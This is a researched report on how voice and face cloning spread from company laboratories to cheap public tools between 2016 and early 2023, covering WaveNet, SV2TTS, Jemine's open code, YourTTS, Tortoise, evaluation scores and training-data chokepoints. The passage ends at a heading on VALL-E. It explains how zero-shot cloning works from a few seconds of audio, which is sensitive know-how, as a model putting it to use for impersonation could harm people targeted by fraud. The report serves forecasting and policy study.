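# How Voice and Face Cloning Became Cheap, and What It Says About the Spread of Dangerous AI Capabilities

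## What cloning a voice or face involves, and how the spread of a capability is measured

Voice cloning means producing new speech that sounds like a particular person. Face cloning does the same for how a person looks in pictures or video, and the results of both are usually called deepfakes. Around 2016, it took a research laboratory or film studio to make a convincing copy. Ten years later, *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) described a model that copies a voice from three seconds of speech. The team, which is part of Alibaba, released the model under a licence that lets anyone run and modify it. In October 2026, *Cloner une voix depuis son PC n’a jamais été aussi simple !* (Duc, 2026) reported on a free program that clones voices on the user's own computer.

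Most of the path between those two points is documented in public papers, code, price lists and news reports of fraud. This makes cloning a useful case for studying how quickly a dangerous AI capability spreads from the few who first have it to everyone else.

### Four ways to copy a person

In text-to-speech cloning, the user types a sentence and the system speaks it in the target's voice. *Voice Cloning*, a survey by Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), divides such a system into three parts. A text-analysis stage works out how to pronounce the words. An acoustic model turns the pronunciation into a compressed description of sound that includes the target's rhythm, pitch and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch). A vocoder then turns the description into audio. In many recent systems, the description is a string of audio codes, which a language model predicts one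 after another, much as a chatbot predicts words.

Voice conversion takes one person's speech and returns the same words, with the same timing, in another person's voice. It keeps the speaker's pauses and laughter, which suits a live telephone call. Generating speech from typed text used to be too slow for live calls, but the smallest Qwen3-TTS model starts producing sound within 97 milliseconds of receiving text.

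Face cloning divides in a similar way, into swapping and animation. Face swapping replaces the face in a filmed performance and keeps the actor's movements, the lighting and the room. Face animation makes an image of the target move, following either another person's filmed expressions or a soundtrack. Animation needs much less source material than swapping, which requires suitable footage, but the system has to generate whatever the image leaves out, such as the teeth or the side of the head.

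Researchers define "voice cloning" differently. Azzuni and El Saddik use the term only for text-to-speech, excluding voice conversion, while some of the researchers they cite use it for anything that imitates a speaker. Two histories of voice cloning can therefore give different starting dates and both be correct under their own definitions.

### Training, fine-tuning and zero-shot cloning

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its output resembles a large set of examples. The Qwen Team trained a model on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. Fine-tuning takes a model that someone else has trained and trains it further on recordings of one person. Azzuni and El Saddik call this speaker adaptation, or few-shot cloning when it works from a few seconds to five minutes of audio. They set the limit at five minutes because more audio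 is hard to get in real life.

Zero-shot cloning involves no training on the target. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues, 2026) defines it as cloning in which a recording of the target, typically three to ten seconds long, serves only as a prompt when the model generates speech. This works because the model has already learned from a great many speakers how voices differ, so the clip only has to indicate which voice to produce. Qwen3-TTS can use the clip in two ways. A separate component can reduce it to a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. Alternatively, the model can take the clip together with its transcript and continue in the same manner, which preserves more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

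The spread of the capability depends on who has to supply the computing time and know-how. The developer trains the model once. Fine-tuning then requires some of both from the user for every new target, while zero-shot cloning requires almost none. Goodarzi and colleagues, who wanted artificial children's speech to improve speech recognition, generated 16,000 utterances in the voices of 80 children, using a single clip of about four seconds from each child and without retraining the cloning model.

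### Scoring a copy

Listeners can judge a voice clone on naturalness (whether it sounds like a human talking) and likeness (whether it sounds like the right person). The standard measure of each is an opinion score, the average of many listeners' ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. In a common variant, listeners compare the clone with a real recording and rate how much better or worse it is.

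In an unusually well-controlled test, *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) compared 20 voice-cloning systems released between 2022 and 2024, all with open weights (anyone can download the trained model). Every system imitated the same speakers, and 200 listeners rated the results. On naturalness, recordings of real people speaking normally averaged only 3.70 out of 5, and the best clones averaged 3.41. On likeness, the real recordings averaged 4.37, and two of the cloning systems averaged 4.37 and 4.39. In this test, the best free systems matched real recordings on likeness but were still slightly behind on naturalness.

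*CLEAR* (2025), a paper presenting a new cloning system, reports a listening test in which real recordings scored 3.68 for likeness and all three cloning systems scored higher, up to 4.03. The clones probably scored higher because a clone imitates the very clip that listeners compare it with, including the mood and the microphone, while a second real recording comes from another moment.

Listeners are expensive, so many papers use speaker-recognition models instead. Engineers build these to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. The model turns each recording into a speaker embedding, and the likeness score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers *a* and *b*:

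similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. For real speech, *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) reports an average score of 0.66 over 100 random pairs of recordings by the same speaker and 0.09 over 100 pairs by different speakers. By that standard, a clone that scores 0.66 is as close to its target as the target's own recordings are to one another on average.

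But the yardstick applies to only one recognition model. *CLEAR* reports likeness scores for the open system F5-TTS of 0.66 under one such model and 0.958 under another. A reader who saw only the second score might think the clone was nearly perfect.

There is also some doubt about what these models pick up. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that the embeddings capture pitch and timbre well but mostly miss rhythm and speaking rate. They also tested how often the models failed to distinguish short clips from long clips of the same speaker. If the models had ignored length, the error rate would have been 50 percent. It was between 30 and 39 percent, so the models were treating length as part of identity. When the test compared clean recordings with copies that had background noise as loud as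 the speech, the error rate fell to 10 percent or less. A good clone of a badly recorded voice can therefore get a lower similarity score because it is cleaner than the original.

More accurate recognition models do not solve the problem. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 combinations of model and training method. It found practically no correlation (0.07) between a model's error rate in recognising speakers and its agreement with human judgments of likeness. The comparison used pairs of real, different speakers, so it tests the models as measures of likeness and provides little evidence about any particular clone.

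Human panels are also limited because, as Carbonneau and colleagues point out, listeners who do not know a speaker are poor judges of that speaker's habits of speech. A panel of strangers therefore cannot measure what the speaker's relative or colleague would notice when a fraudster calls.

### Why scores from different papers do not line up

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, studied listeners' tendency to use the whole rating scale whatever they hear, which makes scores hard to compare between tests. Starting from a test of 187 systems, they ran new tests on roughly the best half, then the best quarter, and so on down to the top 11. One system's score fell by 1.28 points over these tests, although its recordings had not changed. They also traced the published naturalness scores of Tacotron 2, a well-known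 Google system, which scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those studies differed in listeners, sentences and much else, so nobody can say how much of the fall comes from better competition, and Cooper and Yamagishi do not estimate it.

The tables in Azzuni and El Saddik's survey contain many such gaps. YourTTS, an early zero-shot system, scored 2.35 for naturalness in one paper and 3.96 in another. Microsoft's VALL-E has automatic likeness scores from 0.47 to 0.89. The guidelines for reviewers in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) therefore rule out comparing opinion scores across papers or separate listening tests, and describe "naturalness" itself as underspecified. Showing that a free tool has caught up with a laboratory's system requires a test that includes both. Without one, comparing how close each came to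 real recordings in its own test provides weaker evidence, but is better than comparing a 4.2 from one test with a 4.5 from another.

### Six milestones

A lag is the time between two named events, and the history of cloning offers at least six events to choose from.

| Milestone | What has to have happened | What blurs the date |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | Outsiders could hear or see convincing results | Developers choose their best samples |
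| Public code | Anyone could download a program that implements the method | Code may come without a trained model |
| Free tool of comparable quality | A free download matched the first demonstration | Scores from separate tests do not compare |
| Commodity tool | A person without special skill could make a clone at trivial cost | "Trivial" depends on the user |
| First documented misuse | A credible source described a specific harmful case | Earlier cases may have gone unnoticed |
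| Routine misuse | Cases were frequent enough to count, not just to recount | No threshold is standard |

The events need not come in this order. A skilled criminal can work from public code long before a commodity tool exists.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory plays samples in January 2031 from a system that copies a person's singing. In January 2032 a student publishes code for the same method, with audibly rougher results. A free download matches the quality of the laboratory's samples in July 2034, and in January 2036 a phone app does so for pennies. Measured from the laboratory's demonstration, the capability took one year to spread if the endpoint is public code, and five if it is the phone app. Both figures are correct, so an advocate on either side of a policy argument can pick the one that suits their case.

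The right lag to measure depends on the danger. If the concern is harm by a few capable people, the relevant lag may end when code becomes public, or when a free tool of comparable quality appears, three and a half years after the first demonstration. For mass fraud or bullying in schools, the date of the app matters most. The full five years between the first demonstration and wide availability is the adaptation buffer, the time banks, platforms and legislators have to prepare if they start on the day of the demonstration.

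"Comparable quality" can mean comparable to the original demonstration or to the best current system. The free tool of July 2034 equals the laboratory's system of 2031, but the laboratory has presumably improved its system since then. The first comparison shows when the public obtained a given capability, and the second shows how far free tools trail the leaders. That gap can persist indefinitely even while the public's capabilities keep growing. The two measures converge when a technology reaches a performance ceiling, the level beyond which improvement no longer matters. Voice cloning seems close to that ceiling in likeness, because once listeners rate a clone as highly as a real recording, the leading systems have little left to improve.

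### What can hold spread back

Whether a person can clone a voice or face depends on five inputs: published knowledge of the method, training data, computing power, skill and, if a company owns the tool, that company's permission. An input that only a few parties control is a chokepoint, and restricting it could slow the spread of cloning.

Training data no longer looks scarce. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, trace how speech researchers moved from small studio collections to recordings taken from the internet, including more than a million clips of celebrities from YouTube. *OmniVoice* (2026) reports training a zero-shot system for over 600 languages on 581,000 hours of speech, all from open sources. Computing power does not look scarce either, at least for a competitive system of modest size. Training the main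 *CLEAR* model on 50,000 hours of speech took 118 hours on six graphics cards of a type sold for video games.

Permission works differently because a vendor can grant it to one customer and refuse it to another. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's speech models clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio, but only after a consent check. Such a check only constrains people who have no equally good alternative. Open weights provide one, and they also remove several other obstacles, because anyone who downloads a trained model gets the benefit of its developer's knowledge, data and computing power. Users still need the skill to run the model, but programs like the one Duc describes, which combines cloning and video dubbing in one application, reduce the skill required.

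The inputs are also the main reason to be careful when applying this case to other capabilities. Forecasters look to past cases because a capability that does not exist yet has no record of its own. Reasoning from the technology alone can make a lag of six months or of ten years seem plausible. An observed lag at least shows that something of the kind has spread that fast, or that slowly. But it is only one observation, and not a randomly chosen one. People study voice and face cloning because it spread widely and did harm, and fewer people study capabilities that stayed in the laboratory for lack of data or skill. A forecaster who used only the famous cases would therefore overestimate how quickly capabilities spread.

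## 2016 to 2019: voice cloning moves from company laboratories to a student's public code

In 2016, a computer voice that sounded nearly human required about a day of recorded speech from one person and, at first, hours of computing for each second of output. By the summer of 2019, a free program could imitate a stranger's voice from a five-second clip, though not very well. The program used a method from Google, which had published a paper and audio samples a year earlier but had not released the code or its best training data.

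### A day of recordings for one voice

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced WaveNet in September 2016. Most text-to-speech products of the time cut a voice actor's recordings into fragments and glued them together in a new order. WaveNet generated the sound wave itself, one sample at a time, where a sample is a single number giving the height of the wave at one instant. A second of speech took 16,000 of them. The network estimates the probability of each sample *x* given all the earlier ones, so the probability of a whole recording is a long product:

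p(*x*) = p(*x*₁) · p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · p(*x*₃ | *x*₁, *x*₂) · …

A further input specifies which sounds the network should pronounce. Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016) trained the English version of *WaveNet* on 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker. Listeners rated its speech 4.21 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.86 for the best older system and 4.55 for real recordings.

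In DeepMind's announcement, also titled *WaveNet*, van den Oord and Dieleman (2016) wrote that the system produced speech which "mimics any human voice". This claim was overstated. The researchers had trained a single network on 109 people, with about 24 minutes of speech from each, and could switch between them by specifying the speaker, but they could not give it a recording of someone new to copy. They also found that the network improved as they added speakers. This suggested that much of what it learned from one voice carried over to others, which every later method of cloning from a short clip depends on.

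Tacotron 2, which Google described in December 2017, nearly closed the remaining gap in naturalness. Its first network turns letters into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing. A modified WaveNet, acting as the vocoder, then turns the chart into audio. This spared engineers the elaborate pronunciation and timing rules that WaveNet had needed. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, reported a naturalness score of 4.53, against 4.58 for the speaker's own recordings. Listeners who heard the two side by side still slightly preferred the real speaker, mostly because the system occasionally mispronounced a word.

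Tacotron 2 had only one voice, however. It again required 24.6 hours of a professional's speech, and Google used 32 graphics processors to train the vocoder alone. At the end of 2017, a company could make an almost natural artificial voice from the speech of someone willing to spend days in a studio, but Tacotron 2 had not solved the problem of copying someone who had never agreed to make recordings.

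### Why generation was slow

WaveNet can process every position in a recording at once during training, because the whole recording already exists. But it has to generate new audio one sample at a time, because each sample depends on the ones before it. Graphics processors are poorly suited to this long series of small calculations, since they get their speed from doing thousands of calculations at once.

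Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis*, calculated how fast WaveNet could run. It needed at least 60 operations in sequence for each sample, and launching each operation on the processor took five microseconds. The launches alone therefore limited it to about 3,300 samples per second, even if the arithmetic took no time. An ordinary implementation produced about 170. The improved WaveNet of 2017 used 24,000 samples for a second of sound, so at that rate each second of speech took over two minutes to make. According to DeepMind's later retrospective, *WaveNet*, the earliest versions took hours to make each second of audio.

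Google fixed WaveNet's slowness within a year and a half. In *Parallel WaveNet*, van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to match the original's output while producing all the samples at once. This raised the speed from 172 to more than 500,000 samples per second. By October 2017, Google was using the faster model in its Assistant, according to *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017). Kalchbrenner and colleagues took a different approach with WaveRNN, a vocoder that needs five operations per sample instead of 60. It generated 96,000 samples per second on one graphics processor, and a slimmed-down version ran in real time on a phone's ordinary processor, with some loss of quality.

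An outsider who read these papers did not get the same speeds. WaveRNN reached 96,000 samples per second only with custom code for the graphics processor. A standard implementation of the same network produced about 1,600, 15 times too slow for live speech.

### Lyrebird and Baidu work from less audio

While Google was improving naturalness and speed, others were trying to reduce the amount of audio that cloning required. Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up, announced in April 2017 that it could copy a voice from one minute of recordings. Adobe's VoCo, a prototype the company never released, had needed 20 minutes, according to The Robot Report. Lyrebird's demonstration was an artificial conversation about the start-up between Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Alexandre de Brébisson, a Lyrebird founder, told Scientific American (*New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*) that different voices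 share a lot of information, so a system that has already learned several needs little audio to learn another.

The samples would not have fooled a careful listener. Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that he heard a buzzing noise and a faint robotic sheen, and that the voices had no breathing sounds. He thought it would be a few more years before anyone could copy a voice convincingly in real time. NVIDIA, whose graphics cards Lyrebird used, called the demonstration "not completely believable… yet". Lyrebird had also picked the speakers and the clips, so the demonstration gave little evidence of how well the system would copy an ordinary person's voice. But it changed what people expected. Within a week the newsletter Import AI (2017) suggested combining such a system with image generation to turn any politician into a puppet, and predicted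 that propaganda would never be the same.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, published measurements of voice cloning in February 2018. In *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a model on 2,484 speakers and then used it to imitate 108 new people from one to ten short clips of each. They compared two methods. The first fine-tuned the model on the new person's clips, which required a transcript of each clip. The second used a separate network, called a speaker encoder, to produce a speaker embedding from the clips, without transcripts or further training.

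| | Fine-tuning the whole model | Speaker encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from the new person | Audio and transcripts | Audio only |
| Time to clone one voice | 30 seconds to 5 minutes | 1.5 to 3.5 seconds |
| Numbers stored per voice | About 25 million | 512 |
| Likeness from one clip (scale of 1 to 4) | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| Likeness from ten clips (scale of 1 to 4) | 3.16 | 2.85 |

On the same four-point scale, two real recordings of one person scored 3.91, and recordings of two different people scored 1.52. So fine-tuning made better use of extra audio, but with a single clip the two methods were about equally good and the encoder was far quicker. Neither sounded natural, with a best naturalness score of 3.16 out of 5, against 4.66 for real speech. Arık and colleagues had used a simple vocoder without a neural network, and expected that replacing it with WaveNet would help.

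When Baidu's researchers tried to train the encoder together with the speech model, the encoder drifted towards giving everybody the same average voice. So they trained the speech model first, then taught the encoder to reproduce the embeddings that model had given to its own training speakers. This worked, but the encoder could then learn only from people whose speech Baidu already had in transcribed form.

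### Google's three-part system

Google removed that restriction four months later. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a system known as SV2TTS, which consists of three networks that Google trained separately.

The speaker encoder turns a clip into an embedding of 256 numbers. Google trained it to recognise who is talking, a task that doesn't involve producing speech. The training data was 36 million short utterances from 18,000 people in the United States, taken from the company's voice-search recordings. Each utterance had an anonymous speaker label but no transcript.

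The student who later rebuilt the system, Jemine (2019), in *Real-time Voice Cloning*, sets out a single step of the training. The computer takes ten clips from each of 64 speakers, computes an embedding for every clip, and averages each speaker's embeddings into a centre *c*. It then compares a clip's embedding *e* with the centre of every speaker *k*, using the cosine measure that also serves to score finished clones:

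S(*k*) = *w* · cos(*e*, *c*ₖ) + *b*

Here *w* and *b* are two numbers that the network adjusts as it learns. The penalty for the clip is

loss = −log [ exp S(true speaker) / Σₖ exp S(*k*) ]

The penalty is small when the clip is much closer to its own speaker's centre than to the centres of the other 63 speakers. When the computer compares a clip with its own speaker, it leaves that clip out of the average, because otherwise it would partly be comparing the clip with itself.

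The second part, the synthesizer, is a version of Tacotron 2. It attaches the embedding to its internal representation of the text at every step and produces a mel spectrogram of that text in that voice. Training it does require transcripts. Google trained one synthesizer on VCTK, a public set of 44 hours of clean recordings by 109 speakers with mostly British accents, and another on 436 hours of LibriSpeech, a noisier public collection of audiobooks read by 1,172 people. The third part, the vocoder, is a WaveNet that turns the spectrogram into sound. It does not receive the embedding, because the spectrogram already contains the voice's distinctive features.

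A user can clone someone's voice by running a few seconds of that person's speech through the encoder and typing a sentence, without retraining any of the three networks.

Fine-tuning needs transcripts because the model has to generate the same sentence the target recorded, so that the computer can measure how far apart the two versions are. The speaker-recognition task doesn't need transcripts. It trains the encoder to place clips of one person close together even when the words differ, and clips of different people far apart even when the words match, so the encoder has to ignore the words and keep the voice. Once trained, it can use a clip of a person saying anything.

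Baidu's encoder could also work from a new person's audio alone. Google's advance was to train its encoder on recordings labelled only by speaker, which can be noisy and are much cheaper to collect than transcribed ones. The encoder could therefore learn from 18,000 voices, while the synthesizer needed only about a thousand.

### What listeners heard

Jia and colleagues tested the system on speakers who were not in any of the networks' training data, using about five seconds of audio from each. The cloned speech scored 4.20 for naturalness on VCTK and 4.12 on LibriSpeech, against 4.49 and 4.42 for real recordings. It did much worse on likeness to the original speaker.

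| Compared with a real recording of the target | Likeness, VCTK | Likeness, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Another real recording of the same person | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Clone | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| A different person of the same gender | 2.25 | 1.83 |

The bottom row shows why a score of 3 out of 5 is worse than it sounds. On a scale where a different speaker of the same gender scores 0 and the real person scores 100, the VCTK clones score about 43 and the LibriSpeech clones about 48. Listeners heard the correct gender and pitch, but less than half of what distinguishes one person's voice from another's of the same gender.

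Accent accounted for part of the shortfall. The encoder was trained only on North American speakers, so some of the British targets came out with the wrong accent. Likeness on VCTK rose from 2.85 with one second of the target's audio to 3.31 with three, but was no higher with ten (3.18). Jia and colleagues attributed this to the small size of the embedding, whose 256 numbers limited how much it could store about a speaker.

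The synthesizer also needed to be trained on a variety of speakers. The one that Google trained on VCTK's hundred or so speakers scored only 1.82 for similarity when it imitated people from LibriSpeech, almost the same as a random speaker of the same gender.

Google's researchers mentioned the risk of impersonation in the paper and tested whether a machine could still tell the cloned voices from the originals. They gave a speaker-recognition system ten real people and a clone of each, and asked it to treat them as 20 separate voices. Its error rate was 2.86 percent. This suggested that automatic checks could distinguish clones from real voices if someone ran them, but it didn't help a person answering the telephone without one.

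### A master's thesis makes the method public

Corentin Jemine, a data science student at the University of Liège in Belgium, admired Google's samples, but as far as he knew in May 2019, nobody had published a program that produced them. He set out to write one for his thesis. He defended the thesis in the last week of June and made the code public the same month, a year after Google's paper.

A single student could do this because other people had already published most of the parts. For the synthesizer, Jemine took an existing open version of Tacotron 2, removed the WaveNet and added the speaker embedding. For the vocoder, he used a program loosely based on WaveRNN, written by a developer known only as fatchord. It had no paper or documentation, so Jemine worked out how it functioned from the source code and a diagram. He used free tools to cut silences, remove noise and match transcripts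 to audio. He wrote the encoder himself, connected the three parts, and built a graphical interface so that people could use the result without studying it first. When Google's paper left a detail unclear, he wrote to the researchers, and they answered.

Running the system took little hardware. On Jemine's GTX 1080, a graphics card sold for video games, the encoder processed speech about a thousand times faster than real time, and the synthesizer ran at five to ten times real time. Training was more demanding, with four graphics processors used for the synthesizer. In his acknowledgements, Jemine thanked the staff who looked after the university's computing cluster. He trained the encoder for one million steps, compared with Google's 50 million. It was still improving when he stopped because he ran out of time.

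Users avoided all of that. One of Jemine's stated aims is to let people clone voices on consumer hardware with little data, time and effort. According to the project's description, as copied on GitLink, trained models now come with the program, so a home computer is enough.

The thesis is frank about what did not work:

- The voices paused in odd places. The program ignored punctuation, so users had to break up long texts by hand.
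- An early prototype could copy most voices but failed on some unusual ones, and it added noise and artefacts.
- The vocoder kept up with real time only for passages longer than 12.5 seconds, so an ordinary sentence took longer to generate than to say. Jemine wrote that the custom processor code behind Google's speeds was beyond his capabilities.
- He had not finished training the final vocoder when he submitted the thesis.

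Jemine also ran no formal listening test, which he considered out of his reach. He judged the cloning "reasonably good" but not as good as methods that use more audio. His encoder confused speakers 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.14 percent for the version Google had trained on the same public data. He did not trust this comparison, because Google had not explained how it calculated its rate and the two procedures may have differed.

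None of this put people off. In September 2019, Synced's *Clone a Voice in Five Seconds With This AI Toolbox* counted more than 6,000 stars, which work like bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 700 forks, which are copies that other developers make to modify. By then Jemine was working for Resemble AI, a company in Toronto. By October 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *Real-Time-Voice-Cloning* recorded 52,392 stars and 8,767 forks. Stars measure interest better than use, since some of those people presumably never ran the program. Still, thousands of people outside Google now had access to a method that had existed only inside the company, and no one could have withdrawn it.

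### The missing half: Google's recordings

The copies in circulation differed from the system Google had demonstrated. Google's paper gives a good idea of the difference. Jia and colleagues trained several versions of the encoder on different recordings, kept the synthesizer's training data the same, and tested each version on LibriSpeech speakers who were not in the training data.

| Recordings used to train the encoder | Speakers | Naturalness | Likeness |
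|---|---|---|---|
| Part of LibriSpeech (public) | 1,200 | 3.60 | 2.27 |
| The same, plus VoxCeleb (public) | 2,400 | 3.83 | 2.43 |
| The same, plus VoxCeleb2 (public) | 8,400 | 3.82 | 2.54 |
| Google's voice searches (private) | 18,000 | 4.12 | 3.03 |

LibriSpeech and two collections of celebrity interviews from YouTube, VoxCeleb and VoxCeleb2, together gave an outsider 8,400 speakers to train on. Training on these public recordings produced a likeness score of 2.54, compared with 3.03 for Google's private recordings. A stranger of the same gender scored 1.83 and the real person scored 4.33, so the public version covered 28 percent of the range between them and the private version 48 percent. An outsider with Google's exact method and skill, but only the public recordings, would still have lost about two fifths of the likeness that Google achieved.

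The table suggests that the number of speakers alone does not explain the gap. Increasing the number three and a half times, from 2,400 to 8,400, added only 0.11 points, while roughly doubling it, from 8,400 to 18,000, added 0.49. The private recordings were probably also better suited to the job. They were all in American English, like most of LibriSpeech, while the VoxCeleb sets include people speaking other languages, and Jemine suspected that this mixture hurt the training. The experiment changed the number and the kind of recordings at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributed.

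Jemine set out to reproduce the 8,400-speaker version, so 2.54 is a reasonable guess at the best his program could have scored in 2019. The true figure may well have been lower, because his program had a smaller encoder, far less training and a different vocoder.

Public code arrived 12 months after Google's paper, but a free tool as good as Google's samples did not. Better programming alone would not have produced one, because the best training data was a collection of voice searches that only a company with a very popular search engine could have gathered. In 2019, training data was still a chokepoint for quality, though it had not held back the code.

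## 2020 to early 2023: voice cloning becomes a cheap online service

In July 2020, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a film online in which Richard Nixon announces that the Apollo 11 astronauts are stranded on the moon. A speechwriter had written the speech in 1969 in case the landing failed, but Nixon never gave it. The team needed an actor, two specialist companies and more than half a year to make him appear to deliver it. Less than three years later, anyone could copy a voice on a website in a few seconds for about $5.

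### An actor, a Ukrainian company and several weeks

The film first played at a festival in Amsterdam in November 2019, according to Axios' *In a deepfake, Nixon laments a catastrophe that wasn't* (2019). Its public website launched in 2020 on the 51st anniversary of the moon landing, as announced in MIT Open Learning's *On July 20, MIT Virtuality launches "In Event of Moon Disaster"*. Respeecher, a Ukrainian voice-conversion company, supplied the voice.

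Respeecher's software needed recordings of the same words in both voices. According to In Event of Moon Disaster's *Why We Made This Deepfake*, the film-makers played the actor Lewis D. Wheeler a tiny clip of Nixon, recorded him repeating it with the same intonation and timing, and moved on to the next clip when they were satisfied. They collected two to three hours of paired recordings this way. That account mentions thousands of clips, while the project's *Behind the Scenes* page mentions hundreds. The software learned from these pairs how to turn Wheeler's voice into Nixon's. Wheeler then performed the moon speech in 20 full takes, according to Nieman Reports' *How rewriting history with a deepfake moon landing video*, and Respeecher converted his performance. Scientific American's *A Nixon Deepfake, a 'Moon Disaster' Speech* reported that the whole film, including the altered picture,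 took more than half a year.

Using an actor helped a great deal because he supplied the pauses and stresses that a text-to-speech system has to work out from the text. But the customer had to find and pay an actor for every new piece of speech.

*I cloned my voice with AI*, an early 2023 article in Understanding AI, gives the price of this route. Respeecher told the journalist that a project usually took several weeks and cost between four and six figures in dollars. He instead uploaded a 30-minute video of himself reading aloud to a start-up called Play.ht, which produced a clone in a few hours. Play.ht's free plan covered the clone, and its commercial plans started at $39 a month.

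He then mixed five cloned paragraphs with seven real ones and asked people to tell them apart. Listeners who didn't know him well were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. His wife, sister, brother and mother-in-law got all 12 right, but his mother got only five. The test was informal and used volunteers from the internet, but it suggests that a clone that fools strangers can still fail to fool most of the speaker's family.

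The two prices were for different products. Respeecher sold performances good enough for cinema, and in 2022 it won the contract to recreate James Earl Jones's Darth Vader. It could also work from old recordings of a dead president, while Play.ht worked from half an hour of clear speech from a willing customer. An earlier cheap option came from Descript, an audio-editing software company that bought Lyrebird in 2019 and from 2020 let customers generate new speech in their own voices. Descript also needed a lengthy recording, and it asked the owner of the voice to read out a statement of consent. Nobody yet sold a service that could make a good copy of any voice from a short clip.

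### YourTTS and the 2018 standard

Researchers were getting closer to that, and some released their models for free. *YourTTS* (Casanova, Weber and colleagues, 2021) described a zero-shot system from the University of São Paulo and several companies. The researchers published the code and the trained models. They used one data-centre graphics card, public recordings, and a speaker encoder that others had already trained on celebrity interviews from YouTube. The encoder's error rate in recognising speakers was about 2 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the encoder in an earlier system by some of the same researchers.

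The YourTTS version trained on the most speakers scored 4.07 for likeness on people who were not in its training data, and real recordings of those people scored 4.22. The gap was 0.15 points, compared with 1.30 in Google's 2018 test on similar audiobook recordings.

That result probably overstates the likeness. When Microsoft tested the released YourTTS model a year later, it scored 3.45 for likeness against 4.5 for real speech, a shortfall of 1.05. But Microsoft gave the model only three seconds of each speaker, while Casanova and colleagues had used at least five, and Microsoft's listeners also heard a stronger competitor, which tends to lower scores. Both shortfalls are still smaller than Google's in 2018. Scores from separate tests are weak evidence, but they suggest that by December 2021 the public had a free model at least as good at likeness as the one Google had demonstrated three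 and a half years earlier.

YourTTS was worse at cloning voices unlike those in its training data. Its Portuguese training data came from one man, and its likeness scores in Portuguese stayed near 3.1. Fine-tuning on 20 seconds of speech from a Portuguese woman raised her likeness score from 2.77 to 4.43 but made the output slightly less natural. Casanova and colleagues recommended using more than 45 seconds of speech for good quality. They also reported mispronounced words and, for some speakers and sentences, unnatural timing.

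### A strong model from a basement

James Betker, a programmer with a bachelor's degree in computer science, built a voice-cloning model at home and called it Tortoise because it was so slow. He announced the first public code in February 2022 in a post on his blog, Non_Interactive's *DALL E for TTS* (2022), and released trained weights that spring.

Betker borrowed the design from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Tortoise takes a text and a few clips of the target, and works in four steps:

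1. A language model of the same type as GPT-2 writes out many candidate strings of sound codes for the text.
2. A second network scores how well each candidate matches the text, and the program keeps only the best. Before Betker added this step, the speech would regularly get stuck on one dragged-out syllable.
3. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in many small steps, turns the surviving codes into a spectrogram.
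4. A ready-made vocoder turns the spectrogram into audio.

In 2019, outsiders had Google's method but lacked its recordings. Betker scraped recordings from the web instead. *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (Betker, 2023) describes how he collected audiobooks and podcasts, cut them at the silences, and used classifiers he had trained to remove pieces with music, noise, echo or overlapping voices. A speech-recognition model then transcribed the rest. This produced 49,000 hours of clean speech, and he would have gathered more if he had not been short of disk space. He added 896 hours from public research collections. Google's 2018 synthesizer had trained on 436 hours.

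*TorToiSe* (Betker, 2022), his description of the released model, puts the cost of the computer at about $15,000. The computer contained eight RTX 3090s, graphics cards sold for video games. The parts list in *My deep learning rig* (Betker, 2022) suggests that the real figure was a little higher. He refers there to "$2000 GPUs", so eight would cost $16,000, and his eight storage drives cost just under $500 each. He also owned a nearly identical second server, which he rented out to pay for electricity and repairs, and he implies that the pair cost less than $40,000. The training machine probably cost between $15,000 and $20,000. Both servers stood in his basement utility room, which regularly reached 100°F (38°C) until he put them in ventilated enclosures of cinder blocks and sheet metal.

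Betker gives the training time as several months in the model's description and as a year in the later paper, perhaps because the longer figure includes false starts. Either way, he showed that one person could now afford both the computing power and the data.

Betker claimed that Tortoise was more realistic than every earlier text-to-speech model, but he ran no listening test and used an automatic measure he had built himself. He also said that it read books and poetry well but other kinds of speech badly, and he thought its imitations of public figures would not fool most people. Tortoise took two minutes to generate a medium-length sentence on one older graphics card. Betker had doubts about releasing the model at all, and he withheld the details of its training. He decided to release it because he reasoned that if "a tinkerer with a BS in computer science with a ~$15k computer" could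 build it, so could any determined company or government.

### VALL-E turns sound into a table of codes

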